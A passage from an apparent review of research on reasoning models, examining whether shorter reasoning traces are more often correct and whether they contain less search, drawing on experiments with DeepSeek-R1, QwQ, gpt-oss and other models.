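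A within-problem comparison removes this part. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) does it with 16 traces per question. If L is the length of a trace, and c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the calculation is

r = correlation of (L − mean L for that question) with (c − mean c for that question).

In the example with two problems, the length L always equals its mean for the question, so no link between length and success remains. Only questions that a model solves on some attempts and fails on others can show a link, because on all other questions the correctness c always equals its mean.

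Wrong attempts still tend to be longer when they are compared with correct attempts at the same problem. *ShorterBetter* (2025) took 150 problems from five test sets, had two small distillations of R1 attempt each one ten times, and kept only the problems with both right and wrong answers. On the same problem, wrong attempts were on average 5,541 tokens longer than correct ones for one model and 5,910 longer for the other. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Test-Time Scaling of o1-like Models*, made the same kind of comparison with six models and four test sets. Correct attempts were shorter on average for every model on every test set, and the gap was larger for weaker models.

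Comparing attempts at the same problem removes only the influence of difficulty. Two attempts can still begin with different approaches, and the approach may determine both how long the attempt runs and whether it succeeds. So the comparison doesn't show that cutting a long trace short would have made it correct.

### Too short as well as too long

To test whether shorter attempts are always more accurate, Su and colleagues ranked each model's ten attempts at a problem from shortest to longest and averaged accuracy at each rank. They used MATH and GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The R1 distillation was most accurate on its second-shortest attempt on MATH and its fourth-shortest on GSM8K. DeepScaler was most accurate on its shortest attempt on MATH and its second-shortest on GSM8K. In three of the four cases, then, accuracy rose with length and then fell, a shape often called an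 inverted U.

In Su and colleagues' experiment, accuracy falls among the longest attempts partly because they capped every attempt at about 8,000 tokens. An attempt cut off there is among the longest and almost certain to be marked wrong. Hassid and colleagues dropped unfinished attempts, so the lower accuracy of their longest attempts has some other cause.

Marjanović and colleagues found the same pattern in DeepSeek-R1. They sampled 50 traces of up to 32,000 tokens for each AIME 2024 problem and divided each problem's traces into five groups by length. Accuracy rose with length and then fell on several problems, and also on average across all 30. They call the range of lengths with the highest accuracy a "sweet spot" and stress that it differs from problem to problem.

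The results of Hassid and colleagues are compatible with an inverted U. For those results to hold, the shortest attempt only has to beat an average attempt, and that average includes the long failures. A slightly longer attempt could still be better than the shortest.

The pattern also depends on whether the problem is near the limit of what the model can solve. Marjanović and colleagues show this with multiplication, whose difficulty is easy to adjust. DeepSeek-R1 always succeeded with numbers of up to 6 digits and almost always failed with numbers of more than 12 digits, regardless of trace length. Between 7 and 11 digits, accuracy rose with length and then fell considerably. *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling* (2025) finds a similar pattern in competition problems. It divides the attempts at each MATH problem into five groups by length and finds that shorter attempts are clearly more accurate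 at level 5, the hardest level, where models still make mistakes.

*To Think or Not to Think* (2026) describes an experiment that used training to change trace length. It rewarded one version of Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba, for short traces and another version for long ones. Rewarding brevity tended to improve accuracy on questions that the model had solved between a quarter and half of the time. It made almost no difference on the hardest questions and slightly reduced accuracy on the easiest. Rewarding length made traces longer without reliably improving accuracy. At least for this model, some of what it wrote on questions of middling difficulty was making its answers less accurate, which a correlation alone couldn't establish.

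### Choosing answers by length

Choosing between answers by trace length is a practical way to measure how well brevity predicts correctness. Hassid and colleagues propose short-m@k, a method that starts k attempts in parallel and stops all of them as soon as m have finished reasoning. It then takes the majority answer among those m, breaking ties in favor of the answer with the shortest trace. With m = 3 and k = 5, for example, it takes the majority answer from the first three attempts to finish and discards the other two. With m = 1, it uses the answer from the first attempt to finish.

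With m = 1, the method brought LN-Super-49B to 57% accuracy with about 60% of the tokens that ordinary majority voting needed. The advantage of m = 1 shrank as k grew. Majority voting overtook it in three of the four models, and QwQ-32B's accuracy declined slightly. With m = 3, the method beat majority voting for all four models at every token budget and took up to 33% less time.

Figures from Zeng and colleagues make the limit clearer. They used 90 AIME problems. Their R1-Distill-32B is the model that Hassid and colleagues call R1-32B, but their QwQ is an earlier version. Voting between two attempts can't do better than a single attempt, so the first column of the table in effect shows the accuracy of one attempt.

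| Model | Vote of 2 | Shortest of 2 | Shortest of 16 | Majority vote of 16 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R1-Distill-32B | 59.8% | 62.2% | 62.0% | 72.9% |
| R1-Distill-14B | 58.9% | 60.4% | 62.0% | 71.8% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 24.0% | 27.6% | 26.2% | 40.0% |
| QwQ | 41.8% | 40.2% | 40.9% | 51.3% |

Picking the shorter of two attempts helps a little in three of the models. Picking the shortest of 16 adds almost nothing, which makes sense if accuracy peaks somewhat above the minimum length. Majority voting over the same 16 attempts gains 10 to 16 points. Agreement with other attempts is therefore much better evidence that an answer is correct than the shortness of the attempt.

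Zeng and colleagues also combined the two kinds of evidence. If c attempts give a certain answer and their average length is l, that answer's score is

s = c / log l,

and the answer with the highest score wins. Because the logarithm changes so slowly, length does little more than break ties. Suppose three attempts averaging 6,000 tokens give one answer and four attempts give another. The three can only win if the four average more than about 109,000 tokens, well over the limit of 32,000 that Zeng and colleagues set. The combined method raised R1-Distill-32B from 72.9% to 73.8% and lowered QwQ from 51.3% to 50.9%.

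Hassid and colleagues also tested whether models learn better from short traces. They had QwQ-32B write ten responses to each of 1,000 questions, then built one training set from the shortest response to each question, one from the longest and one from a response picked at random. They trained a separate copy of Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct, an ordinary model with 32 billion parameters, on each set. Accuracy over the three competitions was 57.9% after training on short traces, 56.3% on random ones and 56.0% on long ones. The short-trace copy also wrote about 6% fewer tokens than the random-trace copy. A version with 7 billion parameters showed no benefit, scoring 18.0% after training on short traces and 18.2% after training on random ones.

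The gain of 1.6 points is small, and its cause is unclear. The procedure selected responses by length alone, so the set of short traces probably contained more correct answers. The model may have learned from their correctness rather than their brevity.

### How long attempts go wrong

Marjanović and colleagues suggest two ways in which DeepSeek-R1's long traces fail. In one, the model starts with a wrong approach and keeps trying until it gives up, so the trace is long because the attempt was already failing. In the other, the model finds the correct answer, wrongly rejects it while checking, and ends with a different one, so the extra reasoning causes the error.

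Zeng and colleagues tested the second possibility by extending finished attempts at AIME problems. They had noticed that the number of times a model writes "wait" rises almost in proportion to the length of its trace, so long traces contain more self-revision. They removed the final answer from each attempt, added "Wait" or "Alternatively", and let the model continue. After 40 rounds, traces were about three times their original length. The accuracy of QwQ and R1-Distill-1.5B fell steadily. Three stronger models, R1-Distill-14B, R1-Distill-32B and LIMO, improved at first and then fluctuated. Most of their improvement came from attempts that were originally short, as one would expect if some attempts stop too early.

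In every model, revision changed a wrong answer to a right one in fewer than 10% of attempts. QwQ and R1-Distill-1.5B changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. When R1-Distill-32B began with a wrong answer, it kept that answer 72% of the time, and in those cases the extra tokens made no difference. Zeng and colleagues conclude that whether longer reasoning helps depends mainly on the model's ability to revise.

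This experiment shows that added text can cause errors, but it produced that text by prompting the model to doubt itself after it had finished. A model that continues without such a prompt may have detected a real mistake. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) examines unprompted traces and finds that accuracy would be higher if each trace stopped at the first point where the model would answer correctly, rather than running to its natural end. Some attempts therefore lose a correct answer even without a prompt to doubt it. Nobody can apply this stopping rule in practice, since it requires knowing the right answer.

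### Differences between models

Most of the results so far come from DeepSeek-R1, its distillations and QwQ, and not all other models show the same pattern. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025) compares six reasoning models at a fixed level of difficulty. Shorter traces are more likely to be correct for R1, QwQ-32B and DAPO-32B, which the paper calls "short-horizon". It calls the other three, which don't fit this pattern, "long-horizon".

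In *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026) found a similar division. They sampled three traces per problem from each of four models on 150 MATH-500 problems, then sorted each model's 450 traces into tenths by length. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy peaked at 93.3% in its third- and fourth-shortest tenths and was 44.4% in its longest. Its 7-billion-parameter distillation dropped from 91.1% to 24.4%, and QwQ-32B from 93.3% to 73.3%. Qwen3-30B-Thinking scored 100% in its second-shortest tenth, between 68.9% and 77.8% from the fourth to the ninth, and 84.4% in the longest.

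Zhai and colleagues describe Qwen3's curve as essentially flat. That slightly understates the drop in the middle, but Qwen3's longest traces clearly don't fail the way R1's do. They suggest that an unusually long trace is a sign of difficulty in R1, while Qwen3 tends to produce long traces in general, so their length is a poor guide to whether an attempt is going well.

These tenths mix attempts at different problems, and the longest traces presumably include many attempts at the hardest ones, so difficulty explains some of R1's collapse in accuracy. The high accuracy of Qwen3's longest traces is more striking because they should also come disproportionately from hard problems. Zhai and colleagues also plotted each difficulty level separately and still found the steepest decline in R1 and its distillation.

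The length limit may explain another part of the contrast. The paper gives a limit of 8,192 tokens, yet the longest tenth of Qwen3's traces averages 8,898 words, which would normally exceed it. The longest tenth of R1's traces averages 4,525 words and could well be close to the limit. If the limit cut off R1's traces but not Qwen3's, R1 would look worse on its longest traces for a reason unrelated to its reasoning.

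Two newer models do show the inverted U within problems, with accuracy rising and then falling as traces get longer. Marjanović and colleagues repeated their AIME 2024 analysis with Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking-2507, a much larger relative of the Qwen3 model above, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. In both models, correct traces were also shorter on average than incorrect ones. The pattern isn't confined to models that write in R1's style, since gpt-oss-120b's traces are concise and lack R1's repeated returns to earlier steps. None of these within-problem comparisons includes a frontier model released in 2026, so it remains unclear how well the first premise describes current systems.

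### Why a larger budget can still help

Reasoning models rely on test-time scaling, the idea that using more computation to answer a question gives better answers. Many developers let users choose how much of this computation to buy. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026), which tests models on AIME 2026 and other tasks, lists five levels of reasoning effort for Claude Sonnet 5 and for three versions of GPT-5.6. If long attempts are worse, paying for a higher level may seem odd.

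gpt-oss-120b is more accurate at higher reasoning effort levels. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), it scores 56.3% on AIME 2024 at low effort, 80.4% at medium and 95.8% at high, without tools. On AIME 2025, the scores are 50.4%, 80.0% and 92.5%. Yet Marjanović and colleagues found that the same model's correct traces on AIME 2024 were shorter than its incorrect ones.

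The two findings are compatible because they compare different things. Marjanović and colleagues compare attempts that came out short with attempts that came out long. The effort setting changes how much the model tends to write in all its attempts. These invented figures for a single problem show how both patterns can hold at once:

| Setting | Shorter half of attempts | Longer half of attempts | All attempts |
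| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low effort | 2,000 tokens, 60% correct | 4,000 tokens, 40% correct | 50% correct |
| High effort | 10,000 tokens, 95% correct | 20,000 tokens, 85% correct | 90% correct |

At each effort setting, the shorter attempts are more often correct. Raising the effort increases accuracy from 50% to 90%, and even the shorter high-effort attempts are longer than any low-effort attempt. Pooling the two rows would therefore make longer traces appear more accurate.

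A simple length limit can have the same effect. Suppose that out of 100 attempts at a problem, 60 finish within 8,000 tokens and 54 of those are right. The other 40 need up to 30,000 tokens, and 16 of them are right. The longer attempts are less likely to be right (40% against 90%), but a limit of 8,000 tokens would leave only 54 correct answers, while a limit of 30,000 allows 70. Zeng and colleagues found something like this on AIME, where limits below about 16,000 tokens reduced accuracy considerably and raising the limit further helped little.

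Some problems seem to need longer traces. *The Markovian Thinker* (2025) presents Delethink, a method in which a model reasons in successive chunks for up to 128,000 tokens. Across 128 responses to each AIME 2025 problem, longer traces let the model reliably solve several problems that it rarely solved with shorter ones, but didn't help with others. Marjanović and colleagues make the same distinction when they say that their results are not evidence against test-time scaling. A problem may be out of reach for short traces and still have a length beyond which more reasoning does harm.

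The two patterns also occur together outside mathematics. *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical tests, reports that the gpt-oss models do better with higher reasoning effort, and that they use more tokens on the questions they get wrong. The second result comes from comparing different questions, so difficulty may explain much of it.

The first premise therefore applies only to attempts by one model, on one problem, at one effort setting. It doesn't cover the falling token counts that Anthropic and OpenAI report from one model to the next. Even where the premise applies, the evidence is mainly about attempts that run far longer than usual for the problem. An attempt can be shorter than that because the model found the right idea early, but also because it repeated itself less or stopped at the first plausible answer.

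## Whether shorter traces contain less search

The second premise of the argument from brevity is that a shorter trace contains less search. Token counts also include checking and repetition, so some researchers have counted words that suggest a change of direction, and others have mapped the steps that a model abandons.

### Words that suggest backtracking

Hassid and colleagues searched the traces from their experiment for ten words and phrases: "but", "wait", "however", "alternatively", "not sure", "going back", "backtrack", "trace back", "hmm" and "hmmm". They counted each occurrence as a backtrack. These are the averages over the three mathematics competitions:

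| Model | Backtracks in correct traces | Backtracks in incorrect traces | Tokens per backtrack, correct | Tokens per backtrack, incorrect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LN-Super-49B | 106 | 269 | 88 | 70 |
| R1-32B | 95 | 352 | 117 | 63 |
| QwQ-32B | 182 | 269 | 70 | 60 |
| R1-670B | 188 | 323 | 92 | 102 |

R1-32B's incorrect traces contain 3.7 times as many of these words as its correct ones. But incorrect traces are also longer, so they would contain more of almost any common word. Per token, the words are about 1.9 times as frequent in R1-32B's incorrect traces as in its correct ones. In R1-670B's incorrect traces, they are slightly less frequent than in its correct ones, so length accounts for the whole difference in that model's counts.

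Hassid and colleagues also compared traces of similar length. In traces of 5,000 to 10,000 tokens, R1-32B averaged 88 backtracks when it was right and 166 when it was wrong. LN-Super-49B and QwQ-32B also backtracked more when they were wrong in nearly every length band. But R1-670B, the most accurate of the four models, backtracked more in its correct traces in six of the seven bands. Hassid and colleagues conclude that in correct traces, models explore fewer paths in more depth, which fits three of the four models. Each band also mixes attempts at different problems, so difficulty may still explain part of the gap.

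Counting these words is a poor way to measure search, and a trace with 352 of them doesn't contain 352 changes of approach. "But 17 is prime, so it divides one of the factors" is counted as a backtrack because of the word "but", even though it moves the proof forward. The count also misses real changes of approach, such as "Let's try induction instead".

### Turning a trace into a graph

Feng, Kempe and colleagues, in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, tried to identify the abandoned steps directly. They used 198 science questions from GPQA-Diamond and 300 problems from HARP, a collection of US competition mathematics, with 50 problems from each of six difficulty levels. Ten models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Grok 3 mini, DeepSeek-R1 and several versions of Qwen3 and gpt-oss, answered every question 16 times.

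Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with its own reasoning mode switched off, then converted every trace into a graph. Each distinct step became a node, and an arrow joined two nodes if the later step used the result of the earlier one. Claude coloured a node blue if the step succeeded and pink if it belonged to a failed attempt. When a model gave up on an approach and began another, the new branch started from the last step that both approaches shared. The failed-step fraction is

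failed-step fraction = (number of failed steps) / (number of all steps).

For example, two traces might calculate how many zeros 100! (the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 100) ends with. Each is 1,200 tokens long and has eight nodes, including the problem statement and the final answer.

| Node | Trace A | Trace B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Problem statement | Problem statement |
| 2 | Each zero needs a factor of 10, which is 2 × 5 | Multiplies out 10! to look for a pattern (failed) |
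| 3 | Factors of 5 are scarcer than factors of 2, so they decide | Multiplies out 20! (failed) |
| 4 | 20 of the numbers are multiples of 5 | Counts the zeros written in 10, 20, ..., 100 and gets 11 (failed) |
| 5 | 4 of them are multiples of 25 and give an extra 5 | Counts factors of 5 instead, starting with 20 multiples of 5 |
| 6 | The total is 24 | Adds 4 for the multiples of 25 |
| 7 | Checks the method on 10!, which ends with 2 zeros | The total is 24 |
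| 8 | Final answer: 24 | Final answer: 24 |

Traces A and B can't be distinguished by token count, but the fraction of failed steps is 0/8 = 0 in trace A and 3/8 = 0.375 in trace B. Trace A contains explanation and a check in place of failed steps.

"Failed" here means that the model abandoned the step, whether or not the step was wrong. If the model counted the 11 written zeros and answered 11, the trace would have a fraction of 0 because the model abandoned no steps. Feng and colleagues also note that every step in a trace can be blue even when the final answer is wrong.

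After subtracting each question's averages, as was done for length, a lower failed-step fraction went with higher accuracy for all ten models in both mathematics and science. Shorter traces did so for most models. Spending a smaller share of the trace on checking or restating earlier work also usually went with higher accuracy, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed the opposite pattern in mathematics. The correlations in mathematics were clearest on the three hardest levels.

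Temperature might explain part of the correlation. For most models, the 16 attempts at a question used four different temperatures, and a higher temperature might cause both more abandoned branches and more errors. It can't be the whole explanation, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet ran at a single temperature and also shows the correlation.

For nearly all the models, the shortest route through the graph from problem to answer tended to be longer in correct mathematics traces than in incorrect ones, even though correct traces abandoned a smaller share of their steps. This complicates the idea that the best reasoning is the briefest.

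### Choosing among 64 attempts

Feng and colleagues next used each measure to choose among a model's answers. Each model attempted every AIME 2025 problem 64 times, and the researchers took the answer from the attempt with the lowest failed-step fraction, the shortest trace or the least checking (the most checking for Claude 3.7 Sonnet). Choosing by failed-step fraction helped every model, raising accuracy by roughly 5 to 13% over a random choice. Choosing by length or checking helped most models, but choosing the shortest trace did not help gpt-oss-120b.

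Claude 3.7 Sonnet drew the graphs without seeing the correct answers, and it was the weakest of the tested models at mathematics. The gains are therefore unlikely to come from Claude solving the problems itself.

On 180 harder HARP problems, the results were similar for Claude, Grok and DeepSeek-R1. For Qwen, choosing the shortest trace or the one with the least checking reduced accuracy to zero. Feng and colleagues suspect that Qwen had seen these problems in training, but that would not obviously make its shortest traces always wrong. A fault in the data could also produce a score of exactly zero, for example if empty traces were counted as the shortest.

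The paper describes this experiment as a causal test, but choosing among finished traces doesn't change any of them. The experiment shows that the fraction of failed steps predicts correctness well, but not that failed steps cause errors.

### What the extra tokens contain

The failed-step fraction also doesn't measure how much a model searched. A trace with 100 steps and a fraction of 0.2 has 20 abandoned steps, while a trace with 10 steps and a fraction of 0.4 has 4. We can't infer from the fraction's success as a predictor how much of the difference between a short trace and a long one is search.

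Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models*, provide some evidence on this from logic puzzles. They divided traces into individual claims, such as which digit belongs in a certain cell, and used the puzzle program to check whether each claim was true. They then linked the claims into a graph and calculated how far the reasoning concentrated on a few of them. If N is the number of claims in the trace, S is the smallest number that states the solution, and H is the entropy of the reasoning, a measure of how widely it spreads, then its efficiency is

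η = (log N − log S)⁻¹ × (log N − H).

Efficiency is 0 when reasoning is spread evenly over all N claims, so that H = log N, and 1 when it is spread evenly over only S claims. If a trace has N = 400 claims, the solution has S = 16, and reasoning is spread evenly over 80, the efficiency is log 5 / log 25, or 0.5.

Efficiency had no significant correlation with token count, but the amount of verification relative to the reasoning that produced the solution grew with token count. Berdoz and colleagues conclude that extra tokens go mainly into verification. Their plots combine several models, so this isn't a within-problem comparison, but the result is evidence against assuming that a short trace contains little search. The model may have searched just as much and checked less. They also show Qwen3 235B solving the same puzzle twice, once in a focused attempt and once in a diffuse one.

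Simple counts taken from a trace's graph may predict correctness no better than length does. *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes a program that learns to predict correctness from the full graph and does better than earlier methods. But predictions based only on the numbers of nodes and arrows and how densely they connect were worse than predictions based on length alone. The failed-step fraction probably works because it reflects what happened to each branch, which the size of the graph doesn't show.

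All these graphs describe what a model wrote, and some written steps have little influence on its answer. In *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) changed the numbers in one step of a trace, made the model answer immediately, and measured how much its confidence in its original answer moved. They did this once with the preceding steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps changed too, then averaged the sizes of the two effects. On MATH problems, nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's steps and about 35% of Kimi-K2.6's had an effect of at most 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1. Most of these steps were intermediate calculations, which a model may be able to redo without relying on the text, but some were self-checks. A branch that looks like search in the graph could therefore have had little effect on the model's answer.

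### Dead ends that mislead later steps

Feng and colleagues tested whether failed branches cause errors by editing them out of traces. They took 80 incorrect HARP traces from DeepSeek-R1 and 160 from gpt-oss-120b, and used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to mark where each failed branch began and ended. They cut each trace off at the end of a failed branch and had the model continue from there eight times. They repeated this with the branch deleted, and again with a short summary in its place. The table gives the share of continuations that reached the right answer.

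| Model and branch | Branch kept | Branch deleted | Branch summarised |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1, first failed branch | 20.9% | 29.4% | 28.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1, last failed branch | 9.7% | 23.8% | 22.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b, first failed branch | 28.1% | 36.4% | 29.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b, last failed branch | 16.5% | 27.3% | 25.2% |

Deleting the failed branch raised accuracy by 8 to 14 percentage points. The problem, the model and the earlier steps were the same in each comparison, so the branch itself caused the difference. The model had already given up on that approach but was still using the text to predict each new token. In three of the four rows, replacing the branch with a summary achieved most of the gain, which suggests that the details of a failed attempt do more damage than the information that it failed. For gpt-oss-120b's first failed branch, the summary made almost no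 difference.

A long trace can be a sign of a hard problem or a bad start, but some long traces also cause errors. A dead end lengthens the trace and makes the next attempt more likely to fail, and if that attempt fails, it adds another dead end.

Direct traces can also be more accurate without any insight. When an attempt happens to start well, the model has no misleading earlier text in its context, so it does better than when it has to recover from a bad start, even if it understands the problem equally well in both cases.

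The size of the effect is less certain, because all 240 traces had ended in wrong answers. Passages in such traces are probably more misleading than usual, so letting the model rewrite almost any of them should help somewhat. Deleting successful steps of similar length would show how much of the gain is specific to dead ends, but the experiment didn't include that comparison.

Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, found a similar effect with a different method. They gave 11 models a problem along with one or two incorrect solutions, told them to check those solutions first, and compared the results with attempts made from scratch. They chose problems that strong open models solved only some of the time. On ten such problems from AIME 2024, one incorrect solution reduced gpt-oss-20b's accuracy from 52% to 18% and gpt-oss-120b's from 66% to 44%.

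Telling the models that the solution was wrong didn't remove the effect. In a game where solvers combine four numbers to make 24, the models' new attempts were also closer in structure to the incorrect solution than attempts from scratch were. So the models seem to reuse parts of an approach even after rejecting its answer.

Stronger models were much less affected. On the same AIME 2024 problems, GPT-5 dropped from 88.8% to 88.1%, and Gemini 3 Pro stayed at 98.8%. But GPT-5 lost about 6 points on problems from AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025. A complete wrong solution from another model differs from a branch that a model abandons on its own, so these figures don't measure how much GPT-5's own abandoned branches mislead it. Still, they suggest that results from DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss may overstate the problem for newer systems.

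### Sudden changes of approach

A model sometimes abandons a branch with what looks like a flash of insight. DeepSeek-AI highlighted a passage in which R1-Zero stopped, wrote "wait" and re-evaluated its method, and such passages became known as "aha moments". If they show insight, traces that contain them should reach correct answers more often.

d'Aliberti and Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, tested this on more than a million traces. They trained small Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models with GRPO, the method used for R1-Zero, and saved copies throughout training. The tasks were MATH-500, cryptic crosswords and Rush Hour, a puzzle about sliding cars out of a crowded grid. A trace counted as containing a shift only if it had a phrase such as "wait" or "hold on" and GPT-4o judged that the model had then materially changed its plan. On 20 examples, GPT-4o agreed with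 the majority of human annotators 18 times.

Shifts occurred in about 6.3% of all traces. They also tested GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 without further training. In mathematics the results were:

| Model | Traces with a shift | Accuracy without a shift | Accuracy with a shift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.7% | 32.7% | 14.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.5% | 66.1% | 28.2% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 5.0% | 45.7% | 28.2% |
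| GPT-4o | 2.5% | 65.8% | 33.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.0% | 54.3% | 20.4% |

The main text gives a much lower rate for DeepSeek-R1, at most 0.25%, which conflicts with the paper's own detailed results.

Models change course more often on harder problems, which explains much of the gap in accuracy between attempts with and without a shift. When d'Aliberti and Ribeiro compared attempts at the same problem, those with a shift were still less accurate, by about 8 percentage points for both Qwen models and 5 for Llama, each less than half the raw gap. Shifts didn't become more helpful as training went on, or when the model was uncertain about its next tokens.

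They also looked for a stricter kind of aha moment. Earlier saved copies of the model had to have almost always failed the problem and rarely changed approach, and a later copy had to do better in traces where it changed approach than it did overall. In mathematics, fewer than 0.6% of the pairs of problem and saved copy met these conditions.

The experiment's instructions for mathematics limited the output to 750 tokens, which matters for these results because changing approach uses tokens and so made a model more likely to run out. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy of 54% suggests that this happened often, since the same model did far better in Zhai and colleagues' test, which had a much higher limit. The detector also read only the first 4,096 characters of a trace, so it would miss any idea that came later.

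Prompting a model to reconsider had a different effect from its unprompted changes in reasoning. When d'Aliberti and Ribeiro reran each mathematics problem with a sentence telling the model to reconsider, Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. On smaller samples, Qwen2.5-7B gained 6 points and Llama 3.1-8B lost 4.

A later study, *AhaPro* (Guo, Qin and colleagues, 2026), reports more favourable results for shifts. It tested 11 newer models on 400 rebus puzzles, which represent a word or phrase with pictures and the arrangement of letters, and compared the first answer each model favoured in its trace with its final answer. The final answers were more accurate for all 11 models, by 0.6 to 11.4 percentage points, although the gain was statistically significant for only four. Qwen 3.8 Max corrected 23 of 101 wrong first answers and abandoned 6 of 101 right ones. In 22 of the 23 corrections,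 the trace contained a change of interpretation that led to the right answer.

Both findings can be true, because d'Aliberti and Ribeiro compare traces that contain a shift with traces that don't, while *AhaPro* compares the same trace before and after a shift. Suppose that attempts that start well are right 60% of the time and need no shift, while attempts that start badly are right 5% of the time if the model keeps going and 15% if it changes course. Traces with a shift are then far less accurate than traces without one, even though each shift triples the chance of success.

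Rebus puzzles may also prompt more changes of interpretation than mathematics does. In a small trial with 12 problems of each type, Guo and colleagues found 63 substantial changes in 120 rebus traces, 38 in 119 traces on AIME 2024 and only 3 in 120 on MATH-500. The low rates that d'Aliberti and Ribeiro report may be partly due to their use of MATH-500, where models often don't need to change course. Several of the models in *AhaPro* ran with their reasoning mode off, so their written explanations were short and may not resemble ordinary reasoning traces.

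Depending on the model, between 8% and 60% of the improved interpretations that appeared in a trace did not carry over into the reasoning that followed. Guo and colleagues also tested whether earlier reasoning was holding the models back. They stopped two Qwen models after each had noticed a conflict with a wrong answer, then removed the earlier reasoning but kept the evidence and the conflict. This reduced how often Qwen 3.7 Plus kept its wrong answer from 57% to 25% of cases, but increased how often it found the right answer only from 10% to 18%.

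### Why a path was direct

A low failed-step fraction shows that the written reasoning went fairly directly from problem to answer, but not whether the model saw what makes the problem easy, applied a routine method, was lucky or accepted the first answer it reached.

A high fraction of failed steps doesn't rule out insight either. System A's abandoned attempts at the n² + 45 problem would raise its fraction, but it then found the factorisation that made the problem easy. We would miss insights like this if we looked only at direct traces.

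A variant of the question about 100! could separate some of these cases. Trace A starts by counting factors of 5, either because the model worked out what produces a zero or because it had learned to count fives for such questions. The variant could ask how many zeros 100! ends with in base 6. Each zero then needs a factor of 6, which is 2 × 3, and factors of 3 are scarcer than factors of 2, so the answer is 33 + 11 + 3 + 1 = 48. A model that had only learned to count fives would again answer 24, in an equally direct trace.

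## Text written after the answer has been found

A model can reach its final answer halfway through a trace and keep writing. *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) shows a trace in which a model had the correct answer after 500 tokens and then wrote 452 more. According to The Decoder's *Study shows why reasoning models often think far beyond the solution*, the extra text cross-checks, rephrases and reconfirms the answer. Removing this redundant text would make the trace 47% shorter without changing the answer or how the model reached it, including any dead ends.

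### Thirteen answers to 2 + 3

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?*, made the first comprehensive study of this behavior, which they called overthinking. They asked QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from Alibaba, for the sum of 2 and 3. The model gave the answer 13 times in a 901-token response. They counted each passage that contained an explicit answer as a solution and had GPT-4o group the solutions by strategy.

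| Strategy | Solutions that use it | Tokens in the first of them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| States that 2 + 3 is 5 | 1, 6, 11 | 39 |
| Splits the addition into smaller steps | 2, 5 | 109 |
| Counts objects | 3, 4 | 39 |
| Checks by subtraction | 7 | 29 |
| Solves a simple equation | 8 | 29 |
| Converts to binary or Roman numerals | 9, 10 | 19 |
| Considers modular arithmetic or programming | 12, 13 | 59 |

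The first solution takes up 4.3% of the response. The seven solutions that introduce a new strategy take up 36%, and the rest repeats strategies the model had already used.

Chen and colleagues then tested QwQ-32B-Preview and DeepSeek-R1 on MATH-500 and two easier sets of word problems. When a response contained a correct answer, the first solution was correct more than 92% of the time. They gave a lower figure, more than 85%, when they presented the work at a conference in 2025. On MATH-500, each model had produced only about half of its tokens by the end of the first correct solution.

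Chen and colleagues showed how much trace length depends on text written after the answer has been found. They sampled ten responses to each problem in a training set, discarded the wrong ones, and compared the shortest correct response with the longest.

| Correct response | Solutions | Tokens | Share of tokens up to the first correct answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shortest | 2.5 | 1,051 | 69.8% |
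| Longest | 4.1 | 2,259 | 46.0% |

Multiplying the last two columns gives roughly 730 tokens up to the first correct answer in the shortest responses and 1,040 in the longest. The longest responses are about 1,200 tokens longer overall, so around three quarters of the difference comes after that answer. This is only an estimate, because it multiplies averages, and it describes one model from 2024. But it suggests that when two attempts both succeed, the shorter one is shorter mainly because the model stopped sooner after finding the answer. The remaining quarter could come from less searching or a more compact explanation.

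### Finding a place to stop

To measure how early the answer appears, Huang and colleagues use the ratio of the first correct step:

ratio = (number of the step where the correct answer first appears) / (total number of steps).

The ratio is the number of the step where the model reaches the answer, divided by the total number of steps. A trace of 40 steps with the answer in step 20 has a ratio of 0.5, and a ratio of 1 means that the model stopped as soon as it had the answer. On MATH-500, more than half of the correct responses from each of the three models tested (DeepScaleR, Qwen3-8B and a 1.5-billion-parameter distillation of R1) had a ratio below 1. The stronger models did not do substantially better on this measure.

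Their method for finding earlier stopping points is called SAGE, short for Self-Aware Guided Efficient Reasoning. It doesn't use the correct answer. Instead, it relies on the average log-probability that the model gives to the tokens written so far:

Φ = (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₖ) / k,

where pᵢ is the probability of the i-th token and k is the number of tokens. In one version, the program keeps two unfinished traces and samples four possible next steps for each. It keeps the two with the highest Φ out of the resulting eight candidates and repeats the process. When a step ends with the marker that closes the reasoning, the program accepts that trace as finished.

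On 100 MATH-500 problems, a version of the search that kept four traces reached 92% accuracy with responses averaging 2,655 tokens, while ordinary sampling reached 84% with 3,419. Stopping at the first opportunity doesn't by itself explain the gain. When an earlier, token-by-token version of the search ranked candidates only by the probability of the latest token, responses shortened to 2,129 tokens but accuracy fell to 79%.

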